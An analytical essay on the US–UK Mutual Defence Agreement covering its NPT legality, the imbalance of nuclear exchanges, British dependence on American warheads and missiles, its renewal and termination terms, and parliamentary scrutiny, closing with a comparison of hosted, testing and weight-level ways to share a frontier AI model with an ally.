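Australia would therefore have custody of a reactor and the authority to run it, but no access to the fuel, its most sensitive part. The fuel contains enriched uranium, which a country could try to use for a weapon if it removed it. Sealing the module can't make this impossible, since its owner would have it for decades and could try to cut it open. But doing so would ruin a very expensive submarine, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. When Carter spoke, the three governments were still working out with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations'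 nuclear inspectorate, how inspections would apply to a sealed reactor.

Britain's reactor design uses American technology, so the third-country rule requires American permission before any of that technology goes to Australia. The three countries signed a separate agreement in 2024 to allow the transfers. Carter told the committee that the submarine programme also could not go ahead without the Mutual Defence Agreement.

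### The objection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Critics argue that the Mutual Defence Agreement breaks the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. In Article I, the nuclear powers the treaty recognizes, including Britain and the United States, promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, directly or indirectly "to any recipient whatsoever". They also promise not to help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them.

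The argument intensified in June 2004, when the two governments agreed to extend Article III bis for another ten years. Llew Smith, a Labour MP, proposed a parliamentary motion claiming that the extension undermined both countries' commitments under Article I of the NPT. The motion recalled that an NPT conference committee had noted in 1995 that member states disagreed about the nuclear powers' obligations to one another under that article. Forty-three MPs had signed it by late July. The Acronym Institute's *Amendment to the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2004) includes the text of the motion and the government's explanation of the amendment.

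Three campaign groups then commissioned a legal opinion from Rabinder Singh, a leading barrister, and Christine Chinkin, a professor of international law. Singh and Chinkin concluded that it was "strongly arguable" that renewing the Agreement breached the NPT. But the full opinion, in the Acronym Institute's *Mutual Defence Agreement and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, gives little support to the charge in Smith's motion.

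Singh and Chinkin found the Agreement's ban on transferring weapons "on its face in conformity" with Article I of the NPT. They quoted Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State when the treaty was negotiated, who told the Senate that the treaty did not prohibit supplying missiles or other delivery systems without their warheads. They also pointed out that the promise in Article I not to help make weapons covers only help to states that have none. Britain already had them, so the United States could help it in ways that stopped short of handing over a weapon.

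Singh and Chinkin noticed a possible gap between the NPT, which forbids the transfer of "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, and Article V.B, which mentions only atomic weapons. The Agreement narrows this gap by defining atomic weapons to include prototypes and test devices.

A critic could still argue from the word "indirectly" that sending designs, parts and plutonium amounts to delivering a weapon in instalments. Britain's status as a nuclear power wouldn't defeat that argument, because the ban on transfers applies to any recipient. But the critic would have to show that the shipments added up to something close to a complete weapon, and the published figures fall far short of that. Britain also has its own designers and factories to make its warheads.

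Singh and Chinkin based their main argument on Article VI of the NPT, which requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The Agreement is older than the NPT, but they reasoned that each renewal was a new treaty and therefore came after the NPT. Under the international law of treaties, two members of a larger treaty may make a side agreement only if it doesn't harm the other members' rights or undermine the larger treaty's purpose.

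Singh and Chinkin then argued that disarmament was an essential purpose of the NPT. States without nuclear weapons had agreed to stay without them partly in return for a promise of disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them, and at a conference in 2000 the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The stated aims of Article III bis, by contrast, are to improve Britain's readiness and its ability to design and make weapons. Singh and Chinkin took this to mean that Britain intended to continue and even enhance its nuclear programme.

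Rebecca Johnson (2004), in *Renewal of US-UK Nuclear Cooperation 'in Breach of NPT' say Eminent Lawyers*, went further than the lawyers and wrote that the Agreement "directly contravenes" the NPT's essential purposes. She also quoted Miguel Marin Bosch, a former Mexican deputy foreign minister, who considered the Agreement inconsistent with the letter and spirit of the treaty and suggested asking the International Court of Justice for an opinion.

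Pitt-Rashid, replying for the British government, told the Lords committee in 2024 that the Agreement predates the NPT, that Article V prohibits the exchange of weapons, and that Britain remains committed to negotiating in good faith towards disarmament. The Ministry of Defence's memorandum on the 2024 amendment adds that the Agreement doesn't provide for transferring control over weapons either.

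The government has the better case on Article I, because the wording of the two treaties is compatible and even its critics' lawyers largely agreed. Its point about dates is weak, since an old treaty can still conflict with a newer one, and the two governments have amended the older one several times since 1970. On Article VI, neither side is fully convincing. Singh and Chinkin showed that Britain meant to keep and improve its weapons, but a state can do that while it negotiates, and Article VI does not expressly forbid it. The government offered little evidence of negotiating. When Lord German asked what Britain had done in the past ten years, Pitt-Rashid described how Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had made matters worse, and offered to write to the committee with details.

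The objection to transfers may be stronger for the F-35A. Chinkin and Arimatsu (2025) argue in an opinion published by CND that buying the aircraft puts Britain in breach of the NPT. The Mutual Defence Agreement never allows the transfer of a complete weapon, but Britain could use the F-35A in its nuclear role only if the United States released a bomb to a British pilot. Rusk's interpretation permits allies to plan for nuclear war together as long as they do not transfer weapons or control over them, so that release would be the legally difficult step.

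NPT members could settle these disputes by agreeing on what the articles mean. Singh and Chinkin thought that declarations adopted by consensus at the treaty's review conferences should guide its interpretation. But a member of the House of Lords noted in July 2026 that the most recent conference had ended without consensus (Westminster Brief, *Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

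## Reciprocity and dependence

From 2020 to 2023, the United States sent Britain almost nine parts of nuclear weapons and weapons systems for every one Britain sent back. Yet the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement puts many of the same duties on both governments, and American officials say their country gains from it. These facts are compatible because a partnership can be reciprocal in several ways. *Formal reciprocity* means both sides have the same rights and duties on paper. *Material reciprocity* means they give each other things of comparable value. *Strategic reciprocity* means the supplier gains from its ally's strength, even if the ally sends little back.

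### Where the text is symmetrical

The articles on information are formally reciprocal. Each government decides which of its own designs to share, and both have the same secrecy duties, licences to use inventions and third-country rule. The United States still has more power, because Britain depends more on American help than the United States does on British help.

From the start, the articles on equipment and material provided more for transfers to Britain than for transfers to the United States. In 1958, Article III let American suppliers sell Britain a submarine reactor and its fuel, with no matching provision for British sales to the United States. Article III bis has three paragraphs on transfers to Britain and one on transfers the other way. Lord German compared this to a lopsided tennis score when the House of Lords International Agreements Committee took evidence in October 2024.

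The 2024 amendment made the submarine provisions reciprocal, 66 years after the original sale, and extended them to other naval vessels. Lord Fox asked what had changed and which government had wanted the new wording. Joe Pitt-Rashid of the Ministry of Defence called the change "future-proofing" but didn't say who had asked for it. Britain has no plans to use the new provisions, which have so far made the treaty look more equal without changing what the two countries share.

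### What Britain has supplied

Britain's first contribution was ideas, and the Americans were particularly interested in Halliard, the device for which Britain changed its 1958 test programme. Macmillan noted in his diary that its character was "novel and of deep interest to them". The United States therefore learned from a test that Britain had paid for, though the diary doesn't show that any American weapon drew on Halliard. Britain later gave the United States considerable information on submarine design and on making submarines quieter.

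Britain's largest recorded contribution was the 5.37 tonnes of plutonium it sent the United States between 1960 and 1979. In exchange it received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that weapons makers need. The figures come from *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, a historical account the UK government published in 2000. The traded plutonium was almost a third of all the plutonium Aldermaston had acquired by March 1999, and exceeded the 3.51 tonnes then left in Britain's defence stockpile. Another 0.47 tonnes went in each direction, and the details are still secret.

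The exchange took place in three stages:

| Barter | Years | Plutonium sent | Where Britain produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1960–1969 | 0.5 tonnes | Military reactors |
| B | 1964–1969 | 4.1 tonnes | Military reactors and civil power stations |
| C | 1975–1979 | 0.8 tonnes | Military reactors |

Weight is a poor guide to the value of the materials traded, though the quantities look fairly even. Britain had a pressing need for the uranium, much of which fuelled its growing submarine fleet. The United States seems to have needed the plutonium less urgently, since some of it went to civil work such as reactor research. In 1958 the Joint Committee in Congress had already objected to paying far more for British plutonium than it cost to make.

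Some of the plutonium did end up in American weapons, although British documents disagree about whether this included any sent since 1964. The Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a summary of the same review, reports American assurances that it did not. According to the full account, however, the 1964 promise covered only plutonium from civil reactors, and the United States used some of Barter C in weapons. The full account is more believable because it is more specific and includes an awkward admission. It also matches what the defence minister Roger Freeman (1995) had told Parliament, that the American assurance concerned civil reactors and that the fate of the plutonium was otherwise a matter for Washington.

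Britain also supplied test data. When it began testing in Nevada in 1962, it had to share the results with the Americans as a condition of using the site. American scientists were very interested in one design it tested there in August 1979.

Britain's remaining contribution is expertise, above all the second opinion that Aldermaston's scientists give on American problems. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that the Americans "get huge value from that". Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who then ran the US nuclear weapons agency, was just as warm in the Department of Energy's *US–UK Mutual Defense Agreement Marks 60 Years* (2018), calling the Agreement "a cornerstone of our nuclear deterrent". She was speaking at an anniversary celebration, where praise was to be expected.

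### Who gains more

In the Lords in 2024, Lord Anderson asked officials whether the exchange had been largely one-way. Pitt-Rashid would not call it that, but said it was "probably fair to say that we certainly derive great benefit". He also agreed that more materials and goods came into Britain than left it.

Lord Boateng then asked for a figure. Pitt-Rashid replied that the Agreement had certainly saved Britain a lot of money, but he could not say how much, because the savings consisted of "all the things that we did not have to do". Boateng suggested that the United States was subsidizing Britain's nuclear force. Pitt-Rashid agreed, and said that Britain subsidized the American force in return "to some extent". Boateng suggested that Britain still benefited more overall, and Pitt-Rashid confirmed that this was "the net effect".

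Pitt-Rashid had a fair reason for not giving a figure. The saving depends on what Britain would have built by itself, and it might have settled for a smaller force or given up. But the government could estimate the cost of particular items, such as a missile or a test site, and he offered no such estimates. His admission about the overall balance is more important evidence than the missing figure, because he was an official defending the treaty.

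Boateng also asked what would happen if a president wanted to correct the imbalance. Pitt-Rashid said this would be a matter for diplomatic negotiation.

### What the United States gains from a strong ally

The exchange isn't materially equal, but Pitt-Rashid suggested that the United States continues the exchange because it sees a strategic benefit in having Britain as a nuclear power.

During the Cold War, British planners argued that their nuclear force gave the West a "second center of decision-making", in the words of the *United Kingdom Nuclear Overview* by NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit. A Soviet leader who doubted that an American president would risk an attack on New York to defend Europe would still have had to consider what Britain might do. Britain's location was also useful to the United States, because the Thor missiles Britain accepted in 1959 could reach the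 Soviet Union from English airfields.

The argument about two centres of decision works only if Britain could act when the United States would not, which may seem less likely the more Britain relies on American equipment. According to NTI, the British also wanted the force as a hedge in case the American guarantee failed, though it is odd to buy such a hedge from the United States.

The tension is less serious in a short crisis, because the prime minister alone decides whether to fire and a submarine already at sea doesn't need more missiles from the US stockpile in Georgia. But over a decade or two, an adversary could reasonably ask whether the United States would keep supplying the British force if it disliked British policy. Strategic reciprocity also depends on the opinion of whoever is president. If a president decides that a second nuclear force in NATO is worth little, Britain can't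 point to any shipment of comparable value.

### Skybolt, Nevada and the Trident warhead

Critics argue that American help made Britain dependent. Their earliest major example is Skybolt, an American missile that V-bombers could launch from a safer distance. In 1960 Britain cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and chose to buy Skybolt instead. British scientists successfully tested a warhead intended for Skybolt on 7 December 1962. Within days the US government told Britain that it was abandoning the missile, which was expensive and had performed badly in trials.

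Macmillan obtained Polaris instead, and British officials expected to spend £30–40 million adapting the Skybolt warhead to fit it. The alternative was to copy the American Polaris warhead, and in January 1963 a British team spent three days at Livermore learning about it. An exact copy was impossible because British materials were different, so Aldermaston designed a new warhead.

The Skybolt episode supports both sides. Britain lost its planned missile because of an American decision it had no vote in, and it had to buy a replacement from the same supplier. But it had the scientists to design a new warhead quickly, and it ended up with a better force, since submarines are much harder to find than bombers on airfields. Skybolt was also a purchase of equipment, separate from the exchange of designs. Britain relied on the United States for missiles because it had stopped making its own, and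 learning about American warheads hadn't forced it to stop.

Britain's use of the Nevada test site was a different kind of reliance. In 1951, before it had tested any bomb, Britain considered using the American site. That would have been cheaper than an Australian one, but the Americans would have had no obligation to let Britain return. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, also warned that if the bomb failed in front of the Americans "we should look very foolish indeed". Britain tested in Australia instead.

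After 1958 Britain chose to test its nuclear weapons in Nevada because it was more convenient. The Agreement doesn't mention British tests there, but it gave the two governments a framework for arranging them. Britain provided the device and the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans provided almost everything else. The US president had to approve each test. Britain carried out 24 tests in Nevada between March 1962 and November 1991, and closed its Australian range at Maralinga in 1967.

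British staff were preparing another test in 1992 when President George H. W. Bush stopped testing, which surprised people from both countries at the site. President Clinton extended the halt. Britain could not continue alone without finding and equipping a new site, so the American halt ended British testing too, a risk that British officials had identified in 1951.

Britain still deployed its Trident warhead despite the halt, and the first submarine to carry it went on patrol in 1994. In 1998 Britain chose to give up testing permanently by ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It might therefore have stopped testing soon even without the halt, but the halt prevented it from finishing its test programme first.

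Testing in Nevada also complicates the usual evidence of British self-reliance. The air commodore who briefed the Defence Secretary in 1987 credited Britain with finishing the Chevaline warhead by itself, but the warhead's nuclear tests took place in Nevada, in collaboration with Livermore. His dates for the earlier lull, when the Americans restricted their help, are also unreliable. He said Britain stopped testing from 1963 to 1971, but it tested in Nevada in 1964 and 1965, and then not again until 1974.

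Britain bought some of the nuclear material for its Trident warheads from the United States. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, found that most of Britain's costs for developing and producing the warhead were incurred in the United States, which sold it special materials and "certain warhead-related components and services". Britain therefore had no complete supply chain at home. These costs are not evidence of who did most of the design, because materials and nuclear tests are expensive whoever designs the warhead.

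### The replacement warhead and the W93

Britain is developing a successor to its Trident warhead. In a March 2024 paper, the government named it Astraea and promised a "sovereign" warhead developed "in parallel" with the American W93, according to Breaking Defense's *United Kingdom reveals sovereign nuclear warhead name Astraea* (2024).

The two warheads will share the Mk7 aeroshell, the casing that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. In *Nuclear Weapons*, a written answer to Parliament, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) said that Britain would design, develop and manufacture Astraea itself, and that the requirements for each warhead were "sovereign to each nation". The most senior official at the Ministry of Defence had earlier acknowledged "a very close connection, in design terms and in production terms". Both statements can be true, because British scientists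 can design their own warhead but have to fit it into an American casing on an American missile, which restricts their choices.

The strongest evidence of dependence is a letter that Britain's Defence Secretary sent to members of Congress in 2020, when some members opposed funding the W93. It said that their support was "critical to the success" of Britain's own new warhead, and that the future of the British deterrent depended on it too. The Defence Secretary was lobbying, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Matthew Harries quotes the letter in *Dependent Deterrent?*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute. The BBC reported that Britain's factories weren't ready to produce a new warhead and that Britain needed one less urgently than it had implied. Harries thought this too simple, because Britain had to know more about the design before it could finish planning some of those factories.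 An official had told Parliament that a new plant for handling enriched uranium was on hold for this reason. A delay to the W93 could therefore delay British construction and raise its cost, long before Britain needed a finished warhead.

Congress funded the W93, and the US Navy announced in September 2026 that the warhead and its aeroshell had entered engineering and manufacturing development, in which engineers finish the production design and show that factories can make it (Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026)). The Department of Energy planned to start its own development engineering in the 2027 budget year. The W93 should be ready by 2034, according to the London Review of Books' *Britain's nuclear subservience*.

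Astraea is at an earlier stage. In December 2025 Pollard told Parliament that it was still in the concept phase, and he withheld its cost. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Delays, deferment and continuous at-sea deterrence*, it is expected to begin replacing the present warhead in the late 2030s. If both dates hold, Britain has a margin of a few years for an American delay.

Some of the technical work has taken place abroad. *英國逾30年首款核彈頭Astraea亮相 與美國W93/Mk7計畫同步* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of trade press reports, says that British specialists completed a non-nuclear trial at Los Alamos in September 2025 and that another followed in December at EPURE, the facility Britain shares with France. If this is right, Britain has a second partner for some experiments, although France doesn't make the Mk7 or Trident.

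Britain is also spending £15 billion at home on its warhead programme during the current Parliament. Defence Industry Europe's *Britain commits £15 billion to sovereign nuclear warhead programme* (2026) reports this figure and says that Aldermaston's parent organization employs about 9,500 people. The Ministry of Defence expects to spend around £1 billion on research for Astraea over ten years. The US Navy requested $841 million for research on the Mk7 in a single year, up from $619 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. The two budgets cover different work, but two years at the US rate would exceed Britain's ten-year research budget for the warhead. This gives a rough idea of how much Britain saves by using an American aeroshell, and how much it would have to spend if it lost access.

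### If the supply stopped

Defenders of the arrangement think it gives Britain an independent deterrent for less than the price of building everything itself. Britain built atomic and hydrogen bombs without American help, and it still has its own warheads, designers and factories. Its deterrent has also survived several setbacks, including the cancellation of Skybolt and the loss of access to the Nevada test site. On this view, buying American missiles is an ordinary, sensible purchase. Britain could make its own if it had to, as France does, but prefers to spend the money elsewhere.

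Critics answer that Britain can no longer make that choice in time. A country that buys missiles for sixty years loses the engineers and factories it would need to build them. After each shock, Britain turned back to the United States or gave up the activity, so its survival doesn't show that it could manage alone. France kept its missile industry going throughout, so its example is little guide to how fast Britain could rebuild one. On skills, Lord Fox told the Lords that the large civil nuclear programme Britain could draw on in 1958 was virtually dead. Pitt-Rashid said more expertise would always be welcome, but denied that his department felt a particular shortage.

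The two views predict different things if American supply ended:

| What stops | If Britain has cheaper independence | If Britain cannot manage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Design information and scientific review | Aldermaston continues with its own designs, more slowly | Confidence in new designs falls, and Britain can't restore it without nuclear tests |
| The Mk7 and non-nuclear parts | Britain makes substitutes, and Astraea is late and costs more | The present warheads wear out before Astraea is ready |
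| Trident missiles and their servicing | Britain keeps its current missiles working until it has another | The force shrinks and then ends before a replacement exists |

The two views differ on whether Britain could replace each item before the existing stock became unusable. Neither holds that the force would disappear at once.

The evidence supports the defenders on warheads and the critics on missiles. Britain has designed warheads for more than seventy years, including during an earlier period when American help was restricted, and it has a stockpile of plutonium. An aeroshell would be harder to produce alone, but Britain worked on similar technology for Chevaline. However, it has no long-range ballistic missile of its own, and its Trident missiles are serviced in the US state of Georgia.

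Sharing designs and selling equipment had different effects. The American blueprints and the first submarine reactor gave Britain know-how it could build on. The missiles came as finished products with American servicing, so Britain never had to learn to make them.

Britain might not be able to secure its supply by proving its competence, either. NonPro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* argues that politics now sustains the cooperation more than British technical skill does. If so, Aldermaston could do excellent work and still lose American help after an unrelated quarrel.

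Early in 2026 Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, told Prime Minister Keir Starmer that Britain had to choose between leasing new American missiles on the president's terms and building its own. As the London Review of Books recounts, Starmer replied that Davey was proposing a plan "without knowing how much it would cost and how it would work".

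## Duration, renewal and termination

The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement has never had an expiry date, although people often say it used to expire every ten years. Article XII of the original text, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), keeps it in force until both governments agree to end it. Only Article III bis, which allows transfers of nuclear material and weapon parts, had an end date. The two governments repeatedly extended that article until 2024, when they agreed to remove its end date.

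Ministers have helped to spread the mistaken idea that the whole agreement has to be extended. Tim Renton of the Foreign Office told Parliament that the 1984 amendment "extended the agreement" to the end of 1994, according to Hansard. The government's memorandum on the 2004 amendment, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, more accurately describes Article III bis as the part that "is extended every ten years". Extensions before 1984 were shorter.

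If the two governments had let Article III bis lapse permanently, scientists at Aldermaston and Los Alamos could still have exchanged warhead designs under Article II, and the duties of secrecy would have continued. But the United States would have had no authority under the treaty to send Britain more parts or plutonium for its weapons.

The only other time limit was in Article III, which allowed ten years for supplying fuel for Britain's first nuclear submarine. That period ended in August 1968, but the wording stayed in the treaty until 2014.

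### The ten amendments

Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, listed the purposes of the first six amendments for MPs (Hansard, *HC Deb 19 March 1990 vol 169 cc433-4W*). Several of the signing dates come from another ministerial answer (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 November 1983 vol 48 c15W*).

| Signed | What the amendment changed |
|---|---|
| 7 May 1959 | Added Article III bis, with an end date of 31 December 1969, and tightened the third-country rule |
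| 27 September 1968 | Widened the range of transfers |
| 16 October 1969 | Extended Article III bis |
| 22 July 1974 | Extended Article III bis to 1979 |
| 5 December 1979 | Extended Article III bis and slightly reworded the conditions of cooperation |
| 1984 | Extended Article III bis to 1994, added services for processing materials, and protected two new American categories of sensitive information |
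| 23 May 1994 | Extended Article III bis to 2004 |
| 14 June 2004 | Extended Article III bis to 2014 |
| 22 July 2014 | Extended Article III bis to 2024 and allowed the sale of more than one submarine reactor |
| 25 July 2024 | Removed the end date, made the naval provisions reciprocal, and listed the duties that outlast the treaty |

Some of the extensions apparently came late. Article III bis first allowed transfers until the end of 1969. The governments signed an extension that October, but it came into force only on 8 April 1970, according to a list that the Foreign Office minister David Davis gave MPs in Hansard's *HC Deb 20 January 1995 vol 252 cc742-3W* (1995). After the 1979 deadline, the next extension came into force on 25 March 1980. Unless the governments had made an interim arrangement, each delay left them for about three months without authority under Article III bis to send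 each other material. Neither gap seems to have done lasting harm, perhaps because the deliveries could wait. Later extensions were on time, but only narrowly, with the 1994 amendment coming into force eight days before the deadline and the 2014 one two weeks before.

Britain's plutonium barters fit the same schedule. Two ended in 1969 and the third in 1979, so the end dates may have influenced how far ahead the two sides planned their deals.

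They also gave Americans who disliked the arrangement a chance to object. *Pages 23-25 from DEFE 24_1365* (2023), an archive's summary of a British file note, describes trouble over amendments in 1969 and 1974. In 1969 Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, wanted to scrap the whole Agreement. The two sides also had difficulty over an American obligation to supply spare parts for Dreadnought. Congress approved the amendment only after debates and an exchange of notes in which Britain restated its position. In 1974 the British had to convince the Americans that selling Britain materials and services for cash benefited both countries. According to the note, the United States might charge more for enriching uranium in future, and the next negotiations should start early.

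Without a full record of these disputes, the note relies on hints in letters and minutes, so some of the detail may be wrong. But British officials clearly didn't regard renewal as a formality.

### The notice clause

Either government can end Article II, which covers the exchange of information, without the other's consent. Under the 1958 terms, it had to give a year's notice, and termination could take effect only at the end of the first ten years or of a later five-year term. The 1959 amendment, published in the Foreign Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1959), moved the first possible termination date to 31 December 1969. Article III bis was due to expire on the same day, so both governments had a single date by which to reconsider most of the arrangement.

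These terms could delay an exit for years. If a president had decided in February 1974 to end the exchange of designs, the next exit date under the 1959 wording, 31 December 1974, would have been less than a year away. The notice could not have taken effect until the end of 1979, so Article II would have stayed in force for almost six more years.

The current text allows either government to end Article II on a year's notice at any time. This clause predates the 2024 amendment, which changed much else about the treaty's duration. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's text shows that the amendment left the existing paragraph of Article XII as it was and added three more. The consolidated 2014 text from the International Panel on Fissile Materials already contains the clause. The 2014 amendment did not introduce it, because the instrument in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's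 *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2015) makes no change to Article XII. The published text of the 2004 amendment makes no change to that article either.

The change must therefore have come in one of the six amendments the governments signed between 1968 and 1994. The 1984 amendment is perhaps the most likely, since Hamilton said it made major changes to a number of clauses. But he said those changes were meant to protect American information, and he did not mention the notice period.

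Dropping the fixed terms cut the longest wait to end Article II from about six years to one. Britain lost less protection than it might seem, because the United States could stop sharing designs without ending Article II.

### If Washington decided to stop

A US president who wanted to end nuclear cooperation with Britain could stop most of it immediately and without notice. The United States could decline to make the finding on risk that Article I requires, and could refuse to agree on any quantities of parts or uranium. Britain would find it hard to show that the United States had broken the treaty.

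Britain could point out that each government "will" exchange information and that the United States "shall transfer" materials, and argue that a government can't use the conditions to make these promises meaningless. The argument would be strongest if the two governments had already agreed on the quantity, date and terms of a shipment, because the United States would then have a specific obligation to Britain. Even then, the United States could rely on Article I. Britain might have a claim under a sales contract, but under the treaty it could only ask for consultations.

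Formally ending Article II would take a year's notice. If the exchange had already stopped, ending the article would make little immediate difference, but it would make cooperation harder to resume. A later president who wanted to restore the article would probably need a new amendment, which Congress would have to review.

The United States could not end the rest of the treaty without British consent, except on general grounds in international law, such as a serious breach by the other side. Before the 2024 amendment, a president who opposed transfers of material could wait for Article III bis to expire. Now the article stays in force unless both governments agree to delete it, so the president would have to keep refusing individual transfers. The next president could reverse those refusals without a new treaty.

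Britain would keep the designs, parts and materials it had already received. In the 2024 text compiled by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, Article XII lists the duties that would survive the end of the whole treaty:

- keeping the other side's secrets and protecting and accounting for its nuclear material
- using what it supplied only for the purposes the treaty permits
- getting its permission before passing anything to a third country
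- respecting its rights in patents and inventions
- accepting that it gave no guarantee of the information or equipment it supplied.

The United States would owe Britain the same duties. The 1958 text had no such list, so the governments would have had to settle these matters when they agreed to end the treaty. If the United States ended only Article II, the list would not apply, because the articles that impose these duties would still be in force.

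The limit on use could cause disputes, because it generally restricts Britain to defence plans in the two countries' mutual interests, and after a serious quarrel the two governments might no longer agree on what those interests were. The United States would have a weak case for objecting to warheads that it had deliberately helped Britain to build, but a better one if Britain assigned them to a new purpose, such as a European force outside NATO.

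Ending the Mutual Defence Agreement would not automatically end the supply of Trident missiles, which Britain buys under a separate agreement. A president hostile enough to stop sharing designs might well stop selling missiles too. But British scientists could keep using the designs they already had, whereas a government that could only use an AI model hosted by its supplier would lose the model once the supplier cut off access.

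### The argument over scrutiny

Removing the end date also removed a regular occasion for Parliament to examine the Agreement. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee regretted this and proposed that the government report to Parliament every ten years instead. Ministers and other supporters of the change put more weight on continuity. The White House's *Letter to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2024) gave a similar reason, describing the purpose as "broad and enduring cooperation".

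The case for continuity is good. Warheads and submarines take decades to develop and stay in service for decades more, and the 1994 and 2014 extensions came into force with only days to spare. A single opponent as influential as Rickover could have delayed a renewal past its deadline, and Britain had more to lose from such a delay than the United States did.

Parliament had also made little use of the review it lost. In 1995 the Labour MP Llew Smith asked which amendments since 1965 had followed the Ponsonby rule, the convention that the government presented a treaty to Parliament before ratifying it. Davis replied that finding out would cost too much. He also refused to publish the Agreement's technical annex, which is classified. That March, Simpson proposed a motion to reject the 1994 amendment (*Atomic Energy For Defence Purposes*, 1995). Twenty-one MPs signed it, but the amendment had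 already been in force for three months.

The text that the British government gave Parliament in 2004 changed only the end date, from 2004 to 2014. President George W. Bush told Congress that the amendment also revised wording "principally in the Security Annex", according to documents the Acronym Institute collected. The British memorandum did not mention these revisions. They may have been routine, but MPs who read only the British papers would not have known about them.

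Congress received classified material that Parliament did not see. Reagan (1984) sent the relevant committees a classified letter and attachments with that year's amendment, and President Biden's 2024 letter came with a classified addendum.

Parliamentary review was still useful because it made officials explain the Agreement in public. BASIC's *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement Renewal 2014* recounts that the MP Alan Simpson asked the Foreign Secretary in April 2004 whether he planned to lay any amendment before the House, and that the government did so on 21 June. The strongest example is the Lords committee's inquiry. The committee held a hearing because there was an amendment to examine, and there Joe Pitt-Rashid admitted that Britain gains more than the United States. With no end date in the Agreement, decades could pass before another amendment prompts such a hearing.

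The committee's proposal would largely meet the concern about continuity. The Agreement would stay in force whatever a report's findings, so no deadline could interrupt deliveries. A report would also be weaker than a renewal because ministers would decide its contents and Parliament would have nothing to approve or reject. But Parliament had never used a renewal to stop the transfers, so it would lose very little. Preparing a report should also be manageable, because officials from the two countries already hold stocktake meetings, nominally every year. BASIC quotes a minister's statement that one took place at Aldermaston in January 2014.

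The change also weakens the position of critics who think the Agreement breaches the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They can treat the 2024 amendment as a new treaty, as Singh and Chinkin treated earlier renewals, but they can no longer expect a renewal every ten years.

### What Congress can still review

Any future amendment to the Agreement will still have to go to Congress, along with the president's finding on risk. In 2014 the review took 60 session days, according to a State Department spokesperson quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 41*. Davis had told MPs in 1995 that the period was 90 days. Only days in session count, so the wait can last months. The governments signed the 2014 amendment in July, and it came into force in December.

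If nobody proposes an amendment, there will be nothing to send to Congress. The president must still make a finding for each proposed transfer of parts or material, but this does not give Congress another chance to vote on the arrangement as a whole.

Congress has other powers over the exchange that never depended on the agreement having an end date. It decides whether to fund American programmes that Britain relies on, such as the W93 warhead. It could also restrict the exchange through legislation, as it did when it cut Britain off in 1946. Changing the Atomic Energy Act could do this because Article V makes all cooperation subject to each country's laws.

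## Use, testing and possession: three ways to give an ally a frontier AI model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To share one with Britain, the United States might let British officials use the model over the internet, let British scientists test it for dangers, or hand over a copy of its weights. People often call all of these "access", but the arrangements differ in what Britain could do with the model and whether the United States could take it back.

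### Hosted access

With *hosted access*, the model runs on computers that its developer or another supplier controls. Companies offer their strongest models mainly this way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as places to use that model, in addition to Anthropic's own platform. So a cloud company may run the computers, and it can also cut a customer off.

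An ally with hosted access can give the model instructions and see its output, but it can't examine the weights or remove the safeguards. The supplier may also see much of what the ally does. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A defence ministry is unlikely to want a foreign company to hold a month of its questions, so it would need different terms.

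A thief who broke into the ally's computers could take passwords and past answers, but not the model, and the passwords would work only until someone cancelled them. The thief could still try to steal the model from the developer. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If Irving is right, hosting leaves fewer places to steal the weights from but doesn't make them safe.

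### Access for safety testing

To learn what harm a model could do, government testers need to see what it can do with weaker safeguards. The AI Security Institute, which Britain set up in 2023, tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. An ordinary customer who asked the testers' questions would often get a refusal.

During these tests, the developer can keep the weights on its own computers while the testers run their experiments on their own, so it can end a tester's access as easily as a customer's. The developer also decides what the testers may inspect. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that there is no agreement on how much access is adequate, and that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. A thief who broke into the institute might get the testers'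 notes on the model's weaknesses and a login to a less restricted version, which would be more useful than a customer's password.

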